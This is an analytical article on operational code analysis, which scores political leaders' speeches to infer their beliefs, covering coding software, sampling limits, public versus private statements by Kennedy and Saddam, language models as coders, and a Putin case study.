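*The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* gives nine evenly spaced verbal labels for the scores, from "extremely hostile" at −1 through "mixed" at 0 to "extremely friendly" at +1. The analyst uses the label nearest the score. The invented president, with a P-1 of 0.20 and an I-1 of 0.60, would see the political world as "somewhat friendly" and favor a "definitely cooperative" strategy.

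Political speech is polite, so most leaders score as friendly. Dyson and Parent scored a norm group of 11 mainstream leaders who held power at the same time as Putin, and another of five rogue leaders. The average P-1 was 0.48 in the mainstream group and 0.15 in the rogue group. The invented president's "somewhat friendly" P-1 of 0.20 is therefore an unusually dark view, much closer to the rogue average, while the I-1 of 0.60 equals the mainstream average. By these scores, the president sees the world almost as a rogue leader does but means to deal with it as a mainstream leader would. This comparison is more informative than the labels and partly contradicts them.

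Fixed cut-offs cause more trouble when analysts use the scores to sort leaders into types. *The Psychological Assessment of Political Leaders* places each leader on a chart with two axes, strategy (I-1) and personal control (P-4), whose quadrants correspond to Holsti's types. Cooperative leaders are type A if their sense of control is low and type C if it is high. Conflict-oriented leaders are type DEF if it is low and type B if it is high. The book's worked example is a December 1961 speech by Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, who scored +0.41 on strategy and 0.53 on control. These scores made him type C, and the book predicted that he would cooperate while mostly responding to the other side in kind.

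Rusk's control score was just past the midpoint of 0.50. In Dyson and Parent's groups, the average control score is 0.26 for mainstream leaders and 0.18 for rogues, and the average strategy score is positive in both. If the dividing lines are set at the midpoints, the typical leader in each group would be type A, whom Holsti expected to blame war on misunderstanding and favor early talks. The typology is useful only if the analyst instead sets the lines at the averages of a suitable norm group.

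The result therefore depends on which leaders are in the comparison group. Halistoprak, Özdamar and Young compare Donald Trump with other American presidents and express the difference in standard deviations. For example, if a group's average P-1 were 0.48 and its standard deviation 0.14, a score of 0.20 would be two standard deviations below average. If the scores followed a bell curve, only about one leader in 40 would score lower. The same score could be ordinary among leaders of countries at war. Small groups also make the comparison less certain, because one unusual leader in a group of five can change the average substantially.

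### Letting software count

Hand coding limited the early studies to a few speeches per leader. Walker and colleagues used 12 of Bush's and eight of Clinton's, each at least 1,500 words long. Most analysts now use Profiler Plus, a program that Young developed and his company, Social Science Automation, distributes. It applies written rules to the text instead of learning from examples. A rule might count "invade" as a punishment by other when its subject is a foreign country. Automation let Dyson and Parent score more than a million of Putin's words, including everything he said on 13 foreign policy topics over about 16 years.

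The program gives the same result every time and removes the coder's idiosyncrasies, which Dyson and Parent count as an advantage. But when two human coders misread different sentences, their errors partly cancel out over a long text, whereas a faulty rule in the program miscodes every sentence of a given kind in the same direction, so more text does not reduce the error. Finding such errors requires comparing the program's codes with those of careful human readers. The University at Albany's *Leadership Analysis and Influence Operations Laboratory (LA/IO)*, which Young directs, lists one such validation, published in 2024, for the measure of conceptual complexity in Hermann's Leadership Trait Analysis. It lists none for VICS.

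Software made large data sets possible. In *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)*, Schafer and Lambert (2022) presented one that now contains more than 54 million words and includes operational code and Leadership Trait Analysis scores. According to PsyCL's *Leaders* page, it covers 130 leaders from 34 countries, with separate norms for Britain, the United States and the full sample. Young's laboratory has a growing collection with scores for more than 700 leaders.

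The full PsyCL file gives raw counts for each speech. Users must add these up before they apply the formulas, because scoring each speech separately and averaging the scores can give a different result. Suppose the invented president follows the speech with a one-line statement whose only verb is hostile. The speech has a P-1 of 0.20 and the statement has a P-1 of −1, so the average is −0.40. Pooling the verbs gives six cooperative and five hostile ones, for a P-1 of 0.09. The pooled figure is more sensible because it weights every verb equally, while the average gives the statement's one verb as much weight as the speech's ten combined.

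Even ten verbs are far too few. If a leader's verbs were independent draws from a fixed mixture, the 95 percent margin around a P-1 of 0.20 would be about ±0.6 with ten verbs and about ±0.2 with a hundred. PsyCL's *FAQ* treats scores from fewer than 4,000 words as unreliable, and the tables by leader and by year omit them. This makes it hard to follow a leader week by week through a crisis, when a forecast would be most useful, because few leaders say 4,000 words on one subject in a week. Pooling several months of speech would blur the change the analyst wants to see.

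Translation is another limit. Young's laboratory considers machine translation still too weak to convey implied meanings. Sercan Canbolat, a member of the laboratory, has developed an Arabic version of the operational code scheme and helped develop a Turkish one, so researchers can score at least some leaders on what they said in their own language.

### What the verbs leave out

Irony can reverse a score. If a president says that a neighbor "has generously relieved our farmers of their cattle," a reader sees an accusation of theft, but a program that takes "relieved" literally, as a kindness, would record a reward.

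Threats are often harder to code, because speakers have good reasons to leave them vague. "All options are on the table" is a well-known diplomatic threat, but it has no transitive verb, so there is nothing to score. A coder would probably record "We will protect our brothers across the border" as a promise, because "protect" is a friendly verb, while the government across the border would hear a threat of invasion. A human coder who knows the history may catch this, but the scheme's written rules favor the plain meaning. The more a coder departs from those rules, the more the method relies on the personal interpretation it was meant to replace.

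The scale also doesn't record how severe a deed is. An invasion and a trade sanction both count −3 because both are hostile deeds. Any reward cancels any punishment, so a leader who announces a small aid program and a large war in the same speech can score as perfectly balanced.

The category "other" also doesn't distinguish friends from enemies. In the invented speech, the six cooperative verbs might all describe allies and the four hostile ones a single rival. The P-1 of 0.20 would then average two opposite beliefs, making it a poor guide to how the president will treat anyone. Since VICS records the target of each verb, analysts can split the text by topic when they have enough of it. Dyson and Parent did so and found Putin far more hostile when he spoke about terrorism than on other subjects. After a split, though, each part must meet the 4,000-word minimum.

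### Language models as coders

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can consider a whole passage, so they might catch some of what fixed rules miss. The scoring of motives offers a precedent. *Comparing automated Implicit Motive models* (2026) reports that word lists largely failed there because the meaning does not lie in single words. Three language-based tools can now attempt that task. Researchers have also compared models with human judgment on several kinds of political text, most recently in 2025 and 2026.

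The results are best when the model judges a whole text. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues, in *Using large language models to analyze political texts through natural language understanding*, had models summarize party manifestos and then place each party on six policy scales, such as economic policy and immigration. The scores typically correlated between 0.87 and 0.92 with surveys of experts, close to the agreement expected between two separate expert surveys. A repeat three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first run, and other models gave consistent results. The exception was decentralization, where the models diverged from the experts. Parties avoid stating unpopular positions on this issue, but the experts presumably knew what those positions were. A leader's unstated threats raise the same problem, and reading the text better does not solve it if the evidence lies elsewhere.

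Research on populism is closer to the study of leaders because it uses their speeches. In *Populism Meets AI*, Jung, Chatterley and colleagues (2025) gave models the same kind of training that human coders get, using a guide to the concept and ten example speeches with explained scores, from Tony Blair at 0 to Evo Morales at 2. Each model then scored 12 speeches from Britain, Turkey and Montenegro five times. The best models, GPT-5 and Qwen3, came close to the human scores. Most of the others used too narrow a range of scores, rating speeches with no populism too high and the most populist ones too low, though they kept the categories of speech in the right order. Twelve speeches are a small sample. If the same problem occurs when models score beliefs, they would make extreme leaders, the ones governments most want to identify, look more ordinary.

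In *Measuring Politicians' Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025) analyzed single sentences, a unit close to the one VICS uses. They took 15,000 sentences each from German politicians' interviews, Facebook posts and parliamentary speeches, and looked for signs of agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along). Models prompted with instructions, especially DeepSeek-V3, did better than methods that learn from labeled examples. Birkenmaier and Lechner aimed to measure the personality that politicians display in public, and they note that nobody can determine how much of any given sentence comes from character and how much from strategy.

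The least encouraging test is also the most like VICS, because models must apply someone else's coding scheme exactly. For decades, trained coders for the Manifesto Project have sorted the statements in election manifestos into 56 categories, grouped into seven broad domains. Li and Fang (2026), in *Right Domain, Wrong Code*, gave eight models the list of categories with brief rules and examples. On 30,000 statements, the four stronger models chose the right domain 53 to 65 percent of the time and the exact category only 31 to 48 percent.

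Part of the shortfall comes from how the models were tested. The sample deliberately contains many statements from rare categories, and the models ran at low reasoning settings or with reasoning switched off. The human codes are not perfectly consistent either. Li and Fang found 590 cases in which identical wording appeared more than once in the same manifesto, and in 161 of them, or 27 percent, the coders had assigned different categories. Some of these differences may be mistakes, but others may be justified by the surrounding text, which the models were not given. Even ManifestoBERTa, a model trained on the project's own codes, reached only 52 percent on a comparable set of statements.

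VICS should be easier because it has six categories instead of 56, but a similar pattern of errors would affect some scores much more than others. Suppose a model codes the one threat in the invented speech as opposition, which is still hostile but one step milder. P-1 stays at 0.20 because it uses only the direction of each verb. P-2 rises from 0.07 to 0.10. The predictability score (P-3) rises from 0.09 to 0.14 because the verbs now fall into five categories instead of six. An analyst who relies on a model would have more reason to trust P-1 and I-1 than the scores that depend on the exact category.

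Models can also be consistently biased in one direction. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) compared two models with the experts who rate countries for V-Dem, a large project that measures democracy. When the models differed from the experts, one model's ratings were usually too low and the other's too high, and nobody could have predicted which. A consistent bias does little harm if the same model scores the leader and the whole norm group, but it does a great deal of harm if an analyst scores a new leader with a language model and compares the result with norms from Profiler Plus. Figurative language is also still difficult for models. PsyPost's *Trump's speeches stump AI* reports that ChatGPT struggled with the metaphors in four of Trump's speeches from 2024 and early 2025.

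No published study appears to have given a language model the VICS rules and compared its codes, verb by verb, with those of trained people, though some research comes close. In *MDAF*, Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract statements and actions from government texts about China and sort them into standard types of event, which is much the same task as recording who does what to whom. A project at Young's laboratory uses language models to imitate presidents' speech and an existing method to score the imitations on operational code measures. A direct test of VICS coding would need a few dozen hand-coded speeches, and running Profiler Plus on the same speeches would also show how accurate the current standard is.

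## Do public words reveal private beliefs?

Even with perfect coding, an analyst would learn only what a leader said. On October 16, 1962, John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For six days he hid this from the public while he and a small group of advisers argued over whether to bomb the sites. An analyst who scored his public remarks that week would have learned nothing about the missiles or the debate.

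Critics of speech scoring point to speechwriters, translators and the wish to please an audience. These all add error to a score, but deliberate deception is worse because it can reverse the score. Deception is also most likely before a surprise attack, when an accurate forecast would be most useful.

### Speechwriters

Walker and colleagues, who developed VICS, treat a speech as the product of a president's own thinking and of advice from others. They don't try to separate the two, and regard the result as the operational code of the whole administration. That measure is sensible for forecasting American policy in ordinary times, but less useful for forecasting what a president will do after overruling the advisers.

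A president at least chooses to deliver the text. In *Speechwriting, Speechmaking, and the Press*, Benson examines who wrote Kennedy's address to newspaper editors in April 1961, just after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Benson observes that others might have made the same arguments, but only the president could have said those precise words. Delivering them shows that Kennedy was willing to defend them in public, but doesn't establish that he believed them.

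Some of what speechwriters add makes little difference to the scores. For *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, Yamashiro (2017) deleted the religious language from George W. Bush's foreign policy speeches, including prayers, mentions of God and talk of evil, and rescored them. In 15 speeches from the six months after September 11, 2001, the score for the nature of politics (P-1) rose only from 0.21 to 0.22 and the strategy score (I-1) from 0.40 to 0.44. None of the changes was statistically significant. A speechwriter's choice of whether the president "asks" or "warns" another government probably affects the scores more, because VICS scores those verbs.

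### Secret recordings of Kennedy and Saddam

The most direct test is to score the same leader in public and in private, but few leaders leave enough private speech behind. Kennedy is an exception because he recorded more than 248 hours of meetings on a system he kept secret even from his top aides (JFK Library, 2012). *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) uses VICS to compare newly available private records with his well-known public statements, and finds that he was belligerent in private at the start of the crisis.

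In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon also compared Kennedy's public and private words, in *When Public Statements Reveal Private Beliefs*. Later researchers cite his article as evidence that the two match. Both findings could be right, since scores averaged over a long period can agree even if a leader's public and private words diverge for a few days. But other governments may most need to know what the leader thinks during those few days.

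Kennedy may not have spoken freely even in his private recordings. He knew about the microphones and could switch them off, and his secretary often made sure they were off when he forgot, according to the Miller Center's *Kennedy Secret White House Recordings*. He may sometimes have spoken with future historians in mind.

More detailed scores exist for Saddam Hussein. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces found a huge collection of recordings, including about 2,300 tapes on which Saddam is a main speaker. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised him, and did not expect outsiders to hear it. Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh (2014) compared 58,000 words of this private talk with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They ran English translations of both through Profiler Plus. Three of their four measures match operational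 code indexes. The fourth, conceptual complexity, comes from Leadership Trait Analysis. It rises with words such as "possibility" and falls with words such as "certainly."

| Measure | Average of 110 leaders (standard deviation) | Saddam, all topics: private | Saddam, all topics: public | On the United States: private | On the United States: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of others (P-1) | 0.34 (0.19) | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
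| Own strategy (I-1) | 0.54 (0.15) | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.37 |
| Control over events (P-4) | 0.34 (0.04) | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Conceptual complexity | 0.65 (0.04) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Across all topics, Saddam's public and private scores are close. An analyst who had only his speeches would have correctly concluded that he saw the world as more hostile than most leaders did and favored more conflict. The clearest overall difference was in complexity, with Saddam sounding more certain in public than among his ministers.

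Saddam's speeches were a much poorer guide to his views on the United States. About 68 percent of the verbs he used for his own and Iraq's actions were cooperative in public, but only 43 percent were in private, a gap of 3.4 standard deviations in I-1. He also described the United States as more hostile in public than in private. Both differences are what one would expect if he wanted to look like the injured party. The gap in I-1 is unlikely to be due to chance. If about one word in 30 is a scored verb, the private material on the United States contains roughly 90 verbs about Iraq's own actions. That gives the private score a margin of error of about ±0.2, less than half its 0.51 difference from the public score.

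Dyson and Raleigh call these differences of degree, because Saddam was more hostile than average in both settings. They compared his public and private scores on the four measures, for all topics together and for the United States, Iran and Israel separately. In 13 of these 16 comparisons, both scores fell on the same side of the average leader's. They also report that 13 pairs were within one standard deviation of each other, although the scores they print show 12. Three of the four larger gaps concern the United States, whose government had a particular need to understand him.

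The tapes also have limits. Most of the private text comes from a published volume whose editors selected the meetings and cut passages they considered rambling. Saddam may also have been performing for his ministers, and Dyson and Raleigh suggest that only something like a diary could rule this out. Because Saddam was openly belligerent, his record provides little evidence about a leader who speaks of peace while preparing for war.

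### Speeches and interviews

Without secret tapes, researchers often use spontaneous speech, such as answers to reporters, in which a leader has less time to plan and less help from staff. For Leadership Trait Analysis, Hermann asks for at least 50 interview answers of 100 words or more. Operational code researchers have relied more on prepared speeches. Interviews have their own bias because the reporter largely decides what the leader talks about.

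Two studies of George W. Bush show how much the choice can matter. In the first, Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, scored Bush's foreign policy speeches from four periods. Yamashiro reprints the results:

| Period | Speeches | Nature of politics (P-1) | Optimism (P-2) | Control (P-4) | Strategy (I-1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign, from 1998 to January 2001 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
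| In office before September 11, 2001 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Six months after the attacks | 15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| January to July 2007 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

After the September 11 attacks, Bush's speeches described a significantly more hostile world (P-1) and were less optimistic about achieving his goals (P-2). His strategy score also fell, but not significantly. Because P-1 and P-2 had not returned to their earlier levels by 2007, Renshon concluded that the attacks had changed Bush's beliefs permanently.

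The size of that change depends on the starting point. P-1 was 0.22 lower in 2007 than in the months before the attacks, but only 0.08 lower than during the campaign. The higher baseline comes from six speeches, including Bush's inaugural address and his remarks at the christening of an aircraft carrier, both occasions for warm words. More basically, a president whose country has just been attacked has more hostile acts to describe, so VICS would record a lower P-1 even if the attacks had merely confirmed what the president already believed.

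*Stability and change in the personality of a political leader* (Schuring, 2018) repeated the comparison using 14 interviews from before the attacks and 18 from the eight months after. P-1 and P-2, the two scores that had fallen in the speeches, did not change significantly. But Bush appeared to see the future as less predictable and less within his control. His tactics became less cooperative, and he referred more often to threats and punishments.

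Schuring suggests that the difference between prepared and spontaneous speech may explain the conflicting results. But the interviews also covered domestic matters, and some questions came from elementary school pupils. Schuring used a later version of Profiler Plus than Renshon did. Any of these differences could have affected the scores.

Such effects can be large. In the months before the September 11 attacks, Bush's control score (P-4) was 0.33 in speeches and 0.60 in interviews. That gap of 0.27 is bigger than the 0.16 drop Schuring found in the interviews after the attacks. An analyst who compared a new leader's interviews with norms based on speeches could therefore mistake an effect of the source for a feature of the leader. It is safest to compare interviews with other interviews on similar subjects.

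### Is the code a lasting disposition?

If an operational code is a lasting disposition, a leader's scores should change little from year to year. Walker and colleagues found few significant changes in scores from the speeches of the first President Bush and Bill Clinton, but their samples were so small that they could easily have missed moderate changes. They did find that Bush's view of the political world was more negative in 1991, the year of the Gulf War, than in his other years in office.

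Larger shocks have produced larger shifts, as in Carter's scores after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Schuring also cites a study by Huiyun Feng in which all five of Mao Zedong's philosophical beliefs changed with the Korean War. Carter and Mao, like George W. Bush, also had more hostile events to talk about.

Scores also vary by topic. Saddam's public P-1 was 0.14 overall, but −0.06 when he spoke about the United States, −0.07 on Israel and 0.07 on Iran. His P-1 and I-1 were still below the average for other leaders on all three countries, both in public and in private, so his relative hostility was more stable than his exact scores. For a forecast about one country, an analyst should use the leader's recent speech about that country and treat the overall score as background.

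### When the software misreads the speaker

A score can also be wrong when the leader is sincere. In a master's thesis, *The VICS Test*, Luengas (2020) asks whether automated scoring makes right-wing populists look too cooperative. Populists use short, plain sentences whose point often depends on context. At a 2016 rally, Donald Trump complained that "We protect South Korea" while the Koreans "pay us peanuts." Trump wanted allies to pay more for American protection or lose it. Profiler Plus coded both statements as rewards, the friendliest category.

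Luengas also scored a 151-word passage from Boris Johnson's campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The software found 14 verbs to code and marked 11 of them as cooperative, which gave Johnson the highest possible score for a cooperative strategy. The statements marked as cooperative included the claims that the EU "is about economics" and that the Mafia "is interested in olive oil and real estate," although Johnson was comparing the EU to a criminal organization. Neither phrase has a transitive verb, so neither should have counted under the written VICS rules. This looks like a fault in the software, and it could affect any politician who uses irony or comparisons, populist or not.

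The main test covered 41 speeches, about 189,000 words in all, by Trump, Johnson and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. Luengas compared their scores with the averages for 168 politicians. The average for strategy (I-1) was 0.35, while Trump scored 0.32, Johnson 0.36 and Modi 0.76. Luengas had expected nationalists to be less cooperative than other leaders, so he took these ordinary or high scores as a sign of bias.

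The test is too weak to support that conclusion. Luengas counted a leader as no different from the average if the leader's score was within two standard deviations of it. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of leaders would fall within that range, so almost any politician would have seemed to confirm the theory. The expectation that nationalists should score low is also questionable, particularly for Modi, who favored more open trade. Luengas acknowledges the problem with Modi and possible translation errors, and calls the results suggestive rather than definitive.

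The scores picked up some plausible changes. Johnson's I-1 rose from 0.26 to 0.46 after he became prime minister and had to reach a deal with the EU. But Modi's fell from 0.80 to 0.71 when he took office, although Luengas thought his diplomacy had become more cooperative. Translation may have contributed to this mismatch. Luengas cites research in which scores from human and machine translations differed by less than two standard deviations, with no consistent bias toward friendliness or hostility. That is only mildly reassuring, because an error of nearly two standard deviations could make an average leader look like one of the most hostile in the group.

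In a better test, trained people would code the same speeches by hand, as well as speeches by non-populist politicians. If the software scored populists as friendlier than the human coders did, and the difference was smaller for the other politicians, Luengas would be right about populists.

### Does it matter whether the leader means it?

Defenders of speech scoring can also reply that a public position can commit a leader whether or not it is sincere. A president who promises on television to defend an ally will look weak if the ally is invaded and no help comes, so the promise gives the president a reason to act. Katagiri and Min, in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, describe this as a common argument in research on international crises, though they criticize that research. Supporters of the argument hold that public threats are more credible than private ones because backing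 down in front of a large audience damages a leader's standing, while dropping a private threat does little damage.

This reply would justify using speeches to forecast policy, but it abandons the claim that speeches reveal beliefs. If Kennedy defends an ally only because he promised to, his speech predicted the act without showing what he thought. The score then measures declared policy and loses much of its value as a profile of one person, because a successor who felt bound by the same promise would act the same way.

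Commitment is also weaker in some situations. A dictator who controls the newspapers can often reverse a policy with few consequences, and secret operations involve no public promise. Even an elected leader may not feel bound. The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that, despite his strong public rhetoric, Kennedy did not think he had to prevent a communist victory in South Vietnam regardless of the consequences. If speeches predict actions mainly because they commit the speaker, they should work best for public promises in countries where voters can punish a leader for breaking them. If speeches predict covert actions and dictators' decisions equally well, commitment cannot be the whole explanation, and the case that speeches reveal belief is stronger.

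## Have operational codes predicted what leaders did?

Speech scores can be useful to a negotiator even if they don't reveal private beliefs, as long as they predict conduct often enough. There are three kinds of evidence that operational codes predict conduct. In association studies, researchers score leaders across many decisions and check whether the scores rise and fall with what their governments did. In explanations, they start from one past decision and show that the leader's beliefs fit it, which is rarely difficult once the outcome is known. In forecasts, they predict a decision before the leader makes it.

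Much of the literature does none of these. For example, Özdamar and Ceydilek (2020), in *European populist radical right leaders' foreign policy beliefs*, scored seven party leaders and found that they saw the world as more conflictual than the average leader did but favored fairly ordinary means of dealing with it. They did not compare these scores with what any of the seven did. Among studies that do examine leaders' actions, explanations of single cases, such as McLellan's account of Acheson, seem to be the most common. Association studies are fewer, and forecasts published in advance are rare.

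### Two presidents and four conflicts

In 1999 Walker and colleagues compared how the first President Bush dealt with Manuel Noriega in Panama and Saddam Hussein in the Persian Gulf with how Bill Clinton dealt with the Bosnian Serbs and Haiti's military rulers. From 20 speeches, they judged Bush's operational code to be less cooperative and less flexible than Clinton's, and inferred that his administration would also act less cooperatively and less flexibly.

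To test this, they collected what each pair of opponents said and did to each other, as reported in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and coded it on the six-step scale they had used for the speeches. They treated everything one side said or did between two actions of the other side as a single move, and added up the scale values to score it. This gave 159 American moves. The table shows the average score of a move after a cooperative and after a hostile move by the opponent. Negative numbers indicate conflict.

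| Opponent's last move | Bush: Panama | Bush: Iraq | Clinton: Haiti | Clinton: Bosnian Serbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −5.00 | −3.89 | 0.40 | −3.11 |
| Hostile | −3.56 | −4.24 | −10.07 | −4.21 |

American moves were about equally hostile under both presidents, so the prediction that Bush would be less cooperative failed. But Clinton's administration was far harsher after a hostile move by the opponent, while Bush's acted much the same whatever the opponent had just done. Judging by the reported test statistics, this difference accounts for about 3 percent of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained. Nearly all of the difference comes from Haiti. In the other three conflicts, the opponent's last move had no significant effect.

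The scores also gave little reason to expect this result. Flexibility between cooperation and conflict is the index that should show whether a president will respond differently to friendly and hostile moves, and Bush and Clinton scored almost the same on it (0.23 and 0.22). Bush's strategy score (I-1) was slightly more cooperative than Clinton's, at 0.78 to 0.73. The significant differences were that Bush spoke more of promises, Clinton spoke more of rewards, and Clinton mixed words and deeds more evenly.

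A deeper problem is that the test represents beliefs only by which president was in office. Any other difference between the two administrations, such as their advisers or the conflicts they faced, could have produced the same result. Walker and colleagues checked whether Bush's opponents were more hostile and found no significant difference among the four opponents. They acknowledge that they could not test whether a worse history of relations with Panama and Iraq explained the result. With only two presidents and two conflicts for each, no statistical method can separate these influences.

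*Democratic leaders and the democratic peace* (Schafer and Walker, 2006) examined one possible reason that democracies almost never fight one another, which is that their leaders believe other democracies are friendly. Clinton and the British prime minister Tony Blair both described democracies as friendlier than other states and expressed significantly less cooperative beliefs toward nondemocracies. Their governments' behavior during the 1999 Kosovo conflict showed the same difference.

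The leaders' words did agree with their deeds, but this would not have helped a forecaster much. Anyone who knew that Britain and the United States were allies, and that both were in conflict with Serbia, would have expected them to treat each other better than they treated Serbia. It is more useful to know that Blair and Clinton managed the conflict in opposite styles, because both led democracies and so the type of government cannot explain the difference. But Schafer and Walker link those styles to each country's political culture. If they are right, another British prime minister might have acted as Blair did, and a forecaster would have needed a profile of Britain rather than one of Blair.

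### Do hostile words come before the use of force?

A larger study avoids some of these problems. *The Psychological Basis of Threat Perception* (Kazazis 2019), an undergraduate honors thesis that Schafer supervised, used a data set of occasions between 1948 and 1998 when an American president had an opportunity to use military force. An occasion qualified if, for example, it endangered American citizens or threatened an ally's territory. Kazazis had scores for 555 of these occasions.

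The thesis combines three beliefs into one measure of how threatened a president feels. A president scores high by describing others as hostile (P-1), being pessimistic about success (P-2) and seeing little personal control over events (P-4). Kazazis took the scores from speeches given four to six months before each decision, so a president's remarks about the crisis could not affect them. Few studies of leaders measure beliefs before the decision, as a forecast requires.

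Presidents who felt more threatened were more likely to use force. With three other influences held constant (American power, the president's popularity and threats to American economic interests), the estimated chance of using force rose from 70 percent at the lowest level of perceived threat to 87 percent at the highest. That 17-point rise was slightly larger than the effect of any of the other three.

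The predictive gain is small, however. Kazazis reports a statistic called c, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case in which the president used force than to a randomly chosen case in which he did not. Guessing would give 0.5. The value was 0.554 for perceived threat alone and 0.606 for all four influences together. Kazazis incorrectly interprets c as the share of cases the model predicts correctly.

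The base rate makes the result look even weaker. The estimated chance of force never falls below 70 percent as perceived threat varies, so a forecaster who had to answer yes or no would always say "force," whatever the president believed. The president's beliefs might still help an official who wanted a probability, because 70 percent and 87 percent can justify different preparations. But Kazazis does not report how well the other three influences predict without the beliefs, which would show what the beliefs add.

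The association may also be less certain than it looks. The model treats the 555 cases as independent, although they involve only ten presidents and many share nearly the same speeches. And a gap of four months doesn't remove the effect of a long conflict. During the Vietnam War, a president's speeches in the fall and decisions in the spring could both have reflected the fighting.

Walker, Schafer and Lambert (2025), in *Individual Leaders and the State*, found evidence from Israel that violence changes what leaders say. They used the PsyCL data set to score prime ministers Ariel Sharon, Ehud Olmert and Benjamin Netanyahu for each quarter, and compared the scores with the number of terrorist attacks. In quarters with more attacks, the prime ministers' own strategy (I-1) was more conflictual. Their view of others (P-1) and their sense of control (P-4) did not change significantly, which surprised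 the researchers.

The study explains beliefs rather than conduct, but it matters for predicting conduct. If a prime minister's I-1 falls and the army then retaliates, the attacks may have caused both the fall and the retaliation. The evidence suggests that P-1 is less prone to this problem, but 50 quarters in one country can't establish that in general, and George W. Bush's P-1 fell after September 11.

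### A million words from Vladimir Putin

Dyson and Parent's study of Vladimir Putin is the most extensive published profile of one leader by this method. It covers 1,057,709 words, from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. It is a useful test because Dyson and Parent drew conclusions that mattered for policy, and because Putin ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in early 2022.

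They asked whether Putin was a rogue leader, what motivated him, and whether he was a strategist or an opportunist. To answer, they compared him with their norm groups of mainstream and rogue leaders.

| Belief | Putin | Mainstream leaders | Rogue leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature of politics (P-1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Own strategy (I-1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Control over events (P-4) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

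Putin looks like a mainstream leader on the first two beliefs, and Dyson and Parent concluded that he mostly was one. But he was exceptionally hostile on terrorism, including the war in Chechnya. Dyson had reached a similar view in 2001 by reading Putin's words instead of counting them. In that account, Putin reciprocated good treatment from those who followed normal rules, but thought those who broke them deserved unusual and even violent treatment.

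A leader's classification as "mainstream" or "rogue" is a poor guide to whether he will start a war. The mainstream group included George W. Bush and Tony Blair, who invaded Iraq in 2003, while the rogue group included Fidel Castro and Kim Jong-Il, who invaded no country in the years the study covers. Putin's average also came out as mainstream, even though he had sent troops into Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014.

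Averaging also hid how much Putin's tone varied by topic. Dyson and Parent divided his words into 168 files, one for each topic in each year, and averaged the files. A file on China, the topic on which Putin was friendliest, counted as much as a file on NATO or Ukraine.

Dyson and Parent concluded from Putin's score for control that his basic drive was for order and his deepest fear was chaos. They supported this with an episode from 1989, when Putin was a KGB officer in Dresden. As East Germany collapsed, a crowd threatened his post. He asked the Soviet forces nearby for help and was told that "Moscow is silent."

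The episode may be better evidence than Putin's control score, because whether he seems preoccupied with control depends on which norms an analyst uses. His 0.34 is above the mainstream group's average of 0.26, but it equals the average for the 110 leaders with whom Dyson and Raleigh compared Saddam Hussein. The two studies' figures also conflict. Dyson and Raleigh gave Saddam's public speech a control score of 0.36. Saddam is also one of the five rogue leaders in the Putin study, apparently scored from the same 330,000 words, yet that group averages 0.18 with a 95 percent margin of only 0.02 either way. A group of five cannot have so narrow a margin if one member scores 0.36. Either the two studies calculated control differently or one of the figures is wrong.

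Dyson and Parent concluded that Putin was probably an opportunist who seized a chance in Ukraine and blamed NATO later. His P-1 when speaking about the United States, the European Union and NATO averaged 0.54 before 2014 and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, which is as hostile as the rogue group. They then compared the 21 months before Russia's intervention in Ukraine, which they dated to February 28, 2014, with the 21 months after it, and found that his language grew more hostile only after the intervention. They reasoned that a strategist who had long planned to resist NATO would have sounded hostile beforehand. NATO also made up just 2.8 percent of what he said on foreign policy, less than China.

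That argument assumes that Putin's speeches would have revealed his plans. A strategist who wanted surprise would have kept his tone friendly until the operation began, and his scores would have stayed friendly too. Dyson and Parent acknowledge that public and private words can differ, and cite a former American ambassador who could not recall Russian leaders raising NATO's expansion in private talks either. This supports their reading, although Russian leaders had no reason to tell American officials their plans.

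In the one case that Dyson and Parent examined closely, Putin's P-1 score fell after he had acted, so an analyst watching it for a warning in early 2014 would not have received one.

They cautiously advised Western governments to recognize that Putin feared disorder that could remove him from power, and to design rewards and punishments around that fear. Because his beliefs varied so much by subject, they added, governments could also oppose him on some issues and work with him on others.

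### What the profile got right and wrong about 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, after a massive troop buildup under cover of a military exercise, according to Air University, the US Air Force's education center. The invasion was far larger than any operation Putin had ordered before.

Nothing in the profile ruled this out. Dyson and Parent had written that Putin was businesslike when things were going well but willing to "play the thug" when chaos loomed, and had noted that his view of the world was growing more hostile after 2014. Their figure for the West, 0.22, was a better guide to the danger than the overall 0.48. Readers who gave more weight to what Putin had recently said about the countries concerned would have been less reassured than those who remembered the word "mainstream."

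The profile's distinction between rule-keepers and rule-breakers also fits the invasion. By 2022 Putin was justifying the war as the "denazification" of Ukraine, which cast its government as the kind of opponent against whom he had always endorsed violence. But an analyst could have used the distinction to predict the invasion only by foreseeing that Putin would class Kyiv as a rule-breaker, and the profile gives no rule for whom he would class that way.

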